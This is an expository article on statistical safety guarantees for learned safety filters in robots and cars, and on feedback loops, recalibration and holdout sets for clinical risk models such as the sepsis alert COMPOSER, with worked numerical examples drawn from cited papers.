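A safety filter that switches to its backup policy earlier ought to prevent more accidents. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) tests this on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. A learned value V estimates how safe the car would remain under the backup policy, and positive values are safe. The researchers compared V with the outcomes of 10,000 simulated cases and used conformal prediction to find a margin q. The filter uses the ordinary controller only while V − q is above zero, so a smaller miss rate α gives a larger q and an earlier switch.

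Violations did not fall steadily as α decreased. Some of the irregularity is probably due to chance, since each setting had only 50 trials. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the backup policy also contributed, because it had trained mostly on states close to danger. A strict filter switches to this policy while the car is still far from any hazard, where its behaviour can be unpredictable.

They trained five filters the same way from different random starting points. The table compares them at α = 0.06, in order of q.

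| Filter | Margin q | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | | 46% |

The filters with larger margins had more violations. A large q means that V often overestimated safety, and switching earlier did not make up for the poorer filter. Engineers could therefore use q to reject a bad filter before testing it on the road.

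An ensemble of all five filters keeps the ordinary controller in charge as long as any member rates the next state as safe, and otherwise follows the backup policy of the member with the highest value. It had violations in 4% of trials, close to the rate of the best single filter, and the engineers did not have to know in advance which filter that was.

The new switching rule also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration cases came from a car that switched when V reached zero. The deployed car switches when V reaches q, so it visits different states. Tabbara and colleagues therefore certify the finished system on fresh runs. Two violations in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 12%, and that limit would apply only to traffic like that in the runs.

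### Adjusting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does not need exchangeability because it corrects the margin after every prediction. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a changing one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes balance only if one prediction in five is a miss, however the data behaves. After T steps, the average miss rate is within

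(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

of α. If α₁ is also 0.2, this is 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100. A robot that needs protection in its first few seconds at a new site gets little from this guarantee.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a filter with a learned safety critic. After each step, the robot compares the critic's estimate for the action just taken with a new estimate from the resulting state. A drop larger than the margin counts as a miss, and a run of misses makes the filter switch to the backup policy sooner.

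A simulated car had to use camera images to reach goals among obstacles. Out of every 1,000 steps, it spent 287 in unsafe states with no filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter, and 54 and 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The car reached about six goals per run without a filter but only about one with either kind, so using any filter at all caused most of the drop in performance.

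In these results, "unsafe" means that the critic's own estimate was below zero, not that the car hit something. The guarantee has the same weakness because it also relies on the critic's estimates, limiting how often they drop by more than expected. A critic that cannot recognise glass doors would rate every step towards one as safe, so its estimates would not drop and the margin would not grow before the collision. The larger-than-expected drops, or misses, can also cluster, so a 20% average over an hour could include a minute in which every prediction was a miss.

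### Learning when to stop

Goel and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any change in dynamics, but their method needs recordings of an expert working in the target environment. The algorithm receives m source demonstrations that include the expert's actions and n target recordings that show only the states the expert passed through. It keeps the policies in a finite candidate set Π that reproduce every action in the source demonstrations, and chooses one of them to run. It then uses the target recordings to select a small committee from the others it kept. The robot follows the chosen policy and stops when any committee member would act differently.

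For example, every remaining policy might brake correctly on dry roads, while some brake earlier than others on ice. The source data cannot show which is right, so a car following one of them should stop when it reaches ice and the policies' outputs differ.

The guarantee is exact if the policies are deterministic, the expert is in Π and follows the same policy in both environments, and the algorithm selects the committee accurately enough. Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies, at least two, and let k be log₂(5/δ), rounded up. If m = n ≥ 6k ln|Π|, define

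η = √(6k ln|Π| / n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot then stops in at most a fraction 6η of source runs. In the target, its expected cost before stopping is at most the expert's expected cost under the same stopping rule plus 6η times the highest possible cost of a run.

With 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, k is 7 and 6k ln|Π| is about 290, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than about 10,400 demonstrations of each kind. Reducing 6η to 0.1 takes about a million. The experiments used 30 labelled demonstrations and an approximate version of the algorithm, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot stops in the target, and a large shift could make the robot stop in nearly every run.

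The approximate version still worked well in some of Goel and colleagues' simulations, in which an expert took over when the policy stopped. These takeovers closed 99.8% of the gap between the unaided policy and the expert for a pendulum that was 40% heavier than in training, and 51% for a two-legged walker whose motors had 40% of their usual torque. In the source environments, the policies stopped in about 2% of runs. In four of the five environments, simpler rules, such as stopping when enough members of an ensemble disagreed, did about as well.

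With milder changes to the walker, the method closed only 11% to 14% of the gap. It gave no improvement when the walker was shoved once at the start of a run, because the states that followed resembled those in training and so the committee did not trigger a stop.

### Learned filters on unseen obstacles

A learned filter can still work on inputs unlike its training data. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained two filters for a simulated quadcopter in a forest of cylinders with a radius of 0.5 m, then tested them on cylinders with radii from 0.2 to 1.0 m and compared them with a hand-designed filter tuned on the 0.5 m cylinders. The table gives the share of 200 flights that reached the goal safely.

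| Filter | Training size | New sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned correction to measured distance | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Learned safety value | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Hand-designed | 58.5% | 45.0% |

The learned filters' losses of two and four flights could easily be chance. The hand-designed filter's loss of 27 flights is harder to explain that way, but that filter was already poor at the size it was tuned for, so the test does not show how a better hand-designed filter would have performed.

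Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, describe a design feature that may explain the result. The filter takes a map of the obstacles around the robot as an input and produces a new safety function for each map, so a wider cylinder is just a different map. In the first version, the safety value is

h = d − r, with r ≥ 0,

where d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle and r is a learned correction for the robot's motion. Inside an obstacle d is negative, so h is negative whatever the network outputs.

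This protection is limited. A quadcopter that flies at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for an obstacle 1.5 metres away and the network wrongly outputs r = 0, then h is 1.5 and the filter treats the state as safe, even though the quadcopter can no longer brake in time.

In *Sim2CBF* (2026), a neural filter trained with two obstacles succeeded safely in every test with two obstacles, but in only 11% of tests with one obstacle in the centre, a layout that looks easier. Another filter, which calculated safety from updated models as the robot moved, succeeded in at least 94% of tests with either layout. The results suggest that engineers should check whether a filter receives the changed part of the environment as an input, as well as how unusual the change is.

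### COMPOSER

Researchers at the University of California San Diego have used abstention in a hospital with their sepsis model, COMPOSER, which Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues described in 2021. The network converts a patient's data into an internal summary, and a conformal test compares this with stored summaries of septic and non-septic patients from training. If the patient's summary resembles neither group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. This can happen because of faulty data, many missing values or a change in the patients.

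COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, was trained and tested on six groups of patients from two American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.925 to 0.953 in intensive care and 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments. The model labelled as indeterminate about 20% of prediction windows from patients without sepsis and about 8% from patients with it. Abstaining on these windows removed proportionally more potential false alarms than true ones, but it also left some septic patients without a score for part of their stay. If a model gave no score to 8% of septic patients and detected 80% of the rest, its sensitivity for all septic patients would be about 74%.

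In a 2024 paper, Aaron Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two of the university's emergency departments from January 2021 to April 2023. Nurses received COMPOSER's alerts for roughly the last five months. In that period, deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers predicted from the earlier months (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments was 5.0 points higher.

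The researchers did not randomise patients or departments, so changes in staffing or circulating infections over the same months could explain part of the fall. The study also had no comparison group in which COMPOSER scored every patient, so it cannot show whether the indeterminate label contributed to the result or whether an ordinary alert would have done as well.

### When stopping is the greater risk

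When a system abstains, its safety depends on whatever takes over. Seo and colleagues' arm has a fixed base and can usually stop without harm, but a four-legged robot that freezes with two feet in the air may fall over. Suppose freezing in mid-stride causes a fall 30% of the time, while each further step on an unfamiliar floor causes one 2% of the time. If the robot needs three more steps to reach a stable stance, its risk of falling during those steps is about 6%, so it should take them before stopping.

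The warning has to come early enough to leave time for those measures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* points out that a slight scuff of a foot can lead to a fall several steps later. Its critic therefore predicts whether the robot will stay upright over a longer period, and it gives the most weight to the most pessimistic members of an ensemble.

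Handing control to a person has similar problems. Goel and colleagues found that in one version of the video game Space Invaders, handing over to the expert late produced worse results than never handing over. Their analysis assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty, but a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the road. A designer may also decide that a doubtful correction is worse than none. The insulin shield, for example, does not intervene when glucose is close to its lower limit.

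In a hospital, staff may mistake a missing alert for a low risk. If COMPOSER's proportions applied to 1,000 patients, 40 of them with sepsis, it would label about 3 patients with sepsis and 192 without it as indeterminate and give them no score. If nurses examined all 195, they would find about one case for every 60 patients, compared with one in 25 among all 1,000. If nurses ignored all 195, about three patients with sepsis would have no alert. The hospital could keep using its old screening checklist for patients without a score. Those patients would then be no worse off than before the model was introduced, provided that staff still fill in the checklist.

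## When using the model changes the data

Staff respond to a risk score, and their response changes the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check the score. If alerts lead doctors to start antibiotics early, some patients who would have become septic recover instead, and their records show a high score followed by no sepsis. Researchers call this performativity, or a feedback loop.

A difference between hospitals, such as sicker patients, exists before the hospital installs the model and remains if the hospital switches it off. A shift caused by using the model starts when staff first see the scores, may grow as they come to trust them, and should fade if the hospital hides the scores again. This shift can occur even at the hospital whose patients supplied the training data.

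A perfect result before deployment cannot rule out that using the model will change the data. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) use the notation for interventions to explain why. A model fitted before deployment estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome Y for patients with data X. Records made after deployment reflect E[Y|X, do(ρ₀)], where do(ρ₀) means that the hospital calculates the score ρ₀ and gives it to people who can act on it. A silent trial hides the scores, so it can measure only E[Y|X].

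Using a model can also raise the recorded rate of the outcome it predicts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that a hospital may be more willing to readmit patients whom a score has flagged as likely to return. A sepsis alert can have a similar effect, because the cultures and antibiotics it prompts are part of the usual definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after version 2 of Epic's model went live at four health systems. This suggests that any net effect on the rate was small, although version 1 was already raising alerts in the earlier period.

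### When a useful alert looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and correctly predicts that 40% of them will have a harmful event if nobody treats them. The other 900 have a 2% risk. Staff treat every flagged patient, and the treatment halves their risk.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
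| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The alert prevents 20 events, but every measure of its accuracy gets worse. The model now appears to overstate the flagged patients' risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates it, their predicted risk falls to 20%, below the alert threshold of 30%. They then no longer set off an alert, so treatment stops and the event rate returns to 40%.

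The next recalibration restores the original prediction, and the cycle repeats. If the hospital recalibrates every year, the flagged group has 20, 40, 20 and 40 events over four years, or 120 in total. Without recalibration, it would have had 80.

### Repeated updating

Doctors can often vary how much treatment they give, and the effect of repeatedly updating the model then depends on how sharply they respond to the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors treat such patients in proportion to the score and give full treatment at a score of 60%. The first score is 50%, so the patients get five sixths of the full treatment and their risk falls to 17%. A model refitted to these outcomes gives a score of 17%, so doctors treat less and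 the risk rises to 39%. The next scores are 39%, 24% and 34%, and they eventually settle at 30%. If doctors instead give full treatment at scores of 30% or more, and proportionally less below that, the scores end up alternating between 10% and 37%.

Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let h(z) be the risk that remains after doctors respond to a score of z. If higher scores lead to more treatment, h falls as z rises, and h(z) equals z at exactly one score. With repeated updates, the score settles there if doctors' response is gentle enough. If a small rise in the score around that point lowers the remaining risk by at least as much, the score instead tends towards alternating between two values, unless it starts exactly at that point. The proof assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and that nothing else changes between updates, so the problem does not come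 from poor modelling.

A score can stop changing and still lead to poor care. In the example, patients with a score of 30% get half the full treatment, and their risk stays at 30%. Full treatment would reduce it to 10%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but only for the risk that remains after half the treatment.

Liley and colleagues consider ordinary updating appropriate when nobody acts on the score. Their example is EuroSCORE II, which surgeons can use to tell patients their risk without using it to recommend for or against surgery. When it is used this way, adjusting its intercept as surgery improves is much safer than adjusting the intercept of a sepsis alert.

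### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A forecast can also confirm itself if doctors respond to a poor outlook by giving less treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts that those with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients who benefited most.

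Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on accuracy. Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Six-month survival with slow-growing tumours is 60%, with or without radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 300 | 300 |
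| Survivors, fast-growing | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 100 deaths within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A calibration check would show a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital then recalibrated the model, its predictions would accurately include the deaths that the policy causes.

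Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model stays calibrated after deployment only if using it changes nobody's treatment or changes treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. Unchanged calibration is therefore a sign that the model has not changed patients' outcomes.

### When harm goes with better accuracy

The proof covers a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature of the patient, such as fast tumour growth. A self-fulfilling prediction of the radiotherapy kind is harmful under these conditions:

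- Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone, regardless of the feature.
- With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted outcome is good.
- The treatment would have helped the patients who lose it.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The conditions do not include the model's accuracy on past records, so a good external validation gives no protection. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out what a change in AUROC means under other policies.

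| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The earlier alert belongs in the last row, where a lower AUROC means that treatment worked. A hospital that withdrew every model whose accuracy fell would withdraw this alert. An update plan that judges a medical device only by its predictive performance could lead to the same mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing on such measures.

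They ran a numerical experiment, varying the effects of the feature and the treatment within ranges they considered reasonable. Harmful self-fulfilling predictions occurred without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The experiment shows that such cases are possible, but it cannot show how many hospitals have them.

The conditions are most plausible where treatment is scarce or burdensome. Doctors may reserve ventilators for patients likely to survive, and prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. Even in these cases, doctors rarely treated everyone before the score existed, so the real change in treatment is usually smaller than in the proof. Sepsis alerts direct extra treatment to high-risk patients, so they would cause this kind of harm only if the treatment hurt those patients,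 which is less likely for a treatment that has passed a trial. For most alerts, the greater danger is that the model will appear inaccurate because treatment prevented the outcomes it predicted.

That possibility does not excuse every poor result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model's beneficial effect could contribute to findings such as the AUROC of 0.63 for version 1 of Epic's model at Michigan. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, staff would have to prevent about three quarters of the flagged patients' events to lower the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.63. An effect that large would be easy to see in the hospital's overall event rate.

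### Retraining on altered outcomes

The largest test of retraining on altered outcomes is a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would have happened if doctors had acted on models' predictions. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, then measured each model's specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

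| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model that predicts death, after use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Build a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Use both models at once | Each model's effective accuracy fell by 1% to 28% |

A fall in specificity from 80% to 60%, for example, would double the number of false alarms. Retraining causes this because patients saved by treatment enter the new data as survivors with dangerous-looking measurements, so the new model underestimates how dangerous those measurements are. The second scenario shows that using one model can also make another less accurate, since preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths.

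The wide ranges reflect the different assumptions about doctors' behaviour and treatment. A real hospital rarely knows either in advance, so it cannot use the study to predict the loss at its own site. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario.

Retraining can still be useful. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied a calculator of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records that included the COVID-19 pandemic. A fixed version set off their alarm for worsening calibration during the pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The danger of retraining depends on how much treatment prompted by the model has changed the outcomes in the new training data.

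### Policies that change the states they meet

A safety critic's estimate depends on the controller's later actions, so it can be wrong for a new controller even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a critic was trained on data from a robot that always slowed down within a metre of a staircase. From two metres away, a fast step towards the stairs led to a fall 2% of the time, because the robot soon slowed down. Engineers then train a policy that favours speed, and the same step leads to a fall 30% of the time. The critic's estimate is still 2%, so a filter with a 10% threshold allows the step. The filter also has to assess the robot moving fast half a metre from the edge, a state that never occurred in the critic's training data.

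Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this mismatch in pre-training by repeatedly collecting new runs with the filtered policy and refitting the critic to them. This is circular, like updating a risk score, because the filter depends on a critic that is fitted to the filtered behaviour. But failures are tolerable in pre-training, so engineers can repeat the process many times. The mismatch can return in fine-tuning, when the policy keeps changing while the critic stays fixed.

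Engineers can also repeat the hospital's recalibration error. Suppose a controller proposes to cross a wet ramp 100 times, which would cause 30 falls. A filter replaces each crossing with a detour, and the robot falls 3 times. If the log pairs these outcomes with the proposed crossings, a critic refitted to it will estimate a 3% risk of falling on the ramp. The filter will then allow the crossings, and the robot will fall on 30 of the next 100. If the log pairs the outcomes with the detours instead, the critic will correctly learn that detours are safe, but it will get no new data about the ramp. A robot's software can log every action exactly, whereas a patient's record may not show which treatment an alert prompted.

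Changing when a filter intervenes also changes the states the robot visits, so Tabbara and colleagues certified their finished system on new runs. If engineers later change the controller or the switching rule, they need to certify the system again on new runs.

### Recording treatment

A hospital can start by recording which patients had a score, whether staff saw it and what they did. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports Vaid's recommendation that health systems promptly set up a way to track patients affected by predictions. These records cost little compared with a trial, but they do not show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

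One approach is to estimate that risk from untreated patients alone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues discuss this approach for TREWS, a sepsis alert meant to estimate the risk of septic shock under standard care. But doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose they treat 80 of 100 flagged patients and leave the other 20 untreated because they look well. If 3 of those 20 have an event, the untreated rate is 15%, so a model that correctly predicted an average risk of 40% for all 100 appears to overstate the risk almost threefold.

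They prove that a hospital can still monitor a model this way under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and the same recorded data, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This fails in the example if doctors do not record how ill a patient looks. The second is that any bias from those choices stays constant over time. Then, if the rate among untreated patients with a given score rises from 15% to 25%, the true risk at that score has also risen by 10 percentage points, even though neither rate equals the true risk.

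Changes in doctors' trust in the model can break the assumption of constant bias. If doctors come to treat 90 of the 100 flagged patients and leave only the 10 healthiest, the outcome rate among untreated patients falls although nobody's risk has changed. Trust is likely to change, because clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it. High trust also leaves few untreated patients to learn from. Weighting patients by their chance of treatment, as in off-policy evaluation, would require the hospital to estimate that chance while it keeps changing.

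Liley and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead specify exactly how staff should respond to each score. This makes the effect of the score easier to model, but it leaves doctors less room for judgement and may bring the system under medical-device rules.

### Withholding scores at random

A holdout set avoids the problem of doctors' choices. The hospital selects some patients at random, calculates no score for them and gives them its usual care. It then fits the next model to their outcomes. The new model estimates the risk under usual care without the score, though that care may include treatment that doctors choose for other reasons.

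Patients in the holdout set can be harmed because they miss alerts that would have led to treatment. In the earlier example, estimating the flagged group's 40% risk to within about 10 percentage points would require holding out roughly 92 patients who would otherwise have set off an alert. If none of them received treatment, about 18 would have an event that the alert would have prevented. The hospital would also need to hold out many lower-risk patients, because it cannot tell which patients would be flagged without calculating their scores.

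Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holdout sets may still harm fewer patients than the alternatives, since an inaccurate update affects everyone. They prove that, if risks keep drifting and more accurate scores prevent more harm, total harm can grow in proportion to N^(2/3) with holdout sets, where N is the number of patients, but grows at least in proportion to N with ordinary updating or no updating. With 1,000 times as many patients, harm would grow about 100-fold with holdout sets and at least 1,000-fold without them. Achieving the slower growth requires updating the model more often as N increases.

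Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. They consider a score that is updated every five years, with 400,000 pregnancies between updates. Using published results and synthetic data, they estimate that the best holdout set would contain about 10,300 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% interval from 8,100 to 12,400. Their figures imply at most a few dozen extra cases among those women. A small hospital would have to hold out a much larger share of its patients to learn as much.

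Doctors may also learn the score's patterns and apply them to patients without scores. Randomising whole clinics instead of patients reduces this problem. The ethical objection is harder to answer for sepsis than for tooth decay, because a missed sepsis alert can be fatal.

A hospital could randomise the treatment instead of the score. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider this for a model that predicts readmission, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment. When clinicians trust the model's predictions, its positive predictive value looks too low in ordinary records and its negative predictive value looks too high. Randomising appointments removes both biases. Randomising antibiotics for patients with probable sepsis would be much harder to justify.

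### Testing the decision rule

None of these methods directly shows whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to some caregivers and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes. The trial tests the whole decision rule, including the threshold and how staff respond to it. It could detect the harm in the radiotherapy example even though the AUROC rose. It also avoids a weakness of before-and-after studies like the COMPOSER study, in which other changes over the same months could explain the result.

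Such a trial needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The earlier estimate for a sepsis trial was 6,400 septic patients. If each ward contributed 50 of these patients and 2% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between wards, the number would almost double, to about 12,700. The result would apply to the version of the model the researchers tested, so a major update might need another trial. However, patients on the wards without the model also form a holdout set, whose outcomes the hospital can use to fit the next version.
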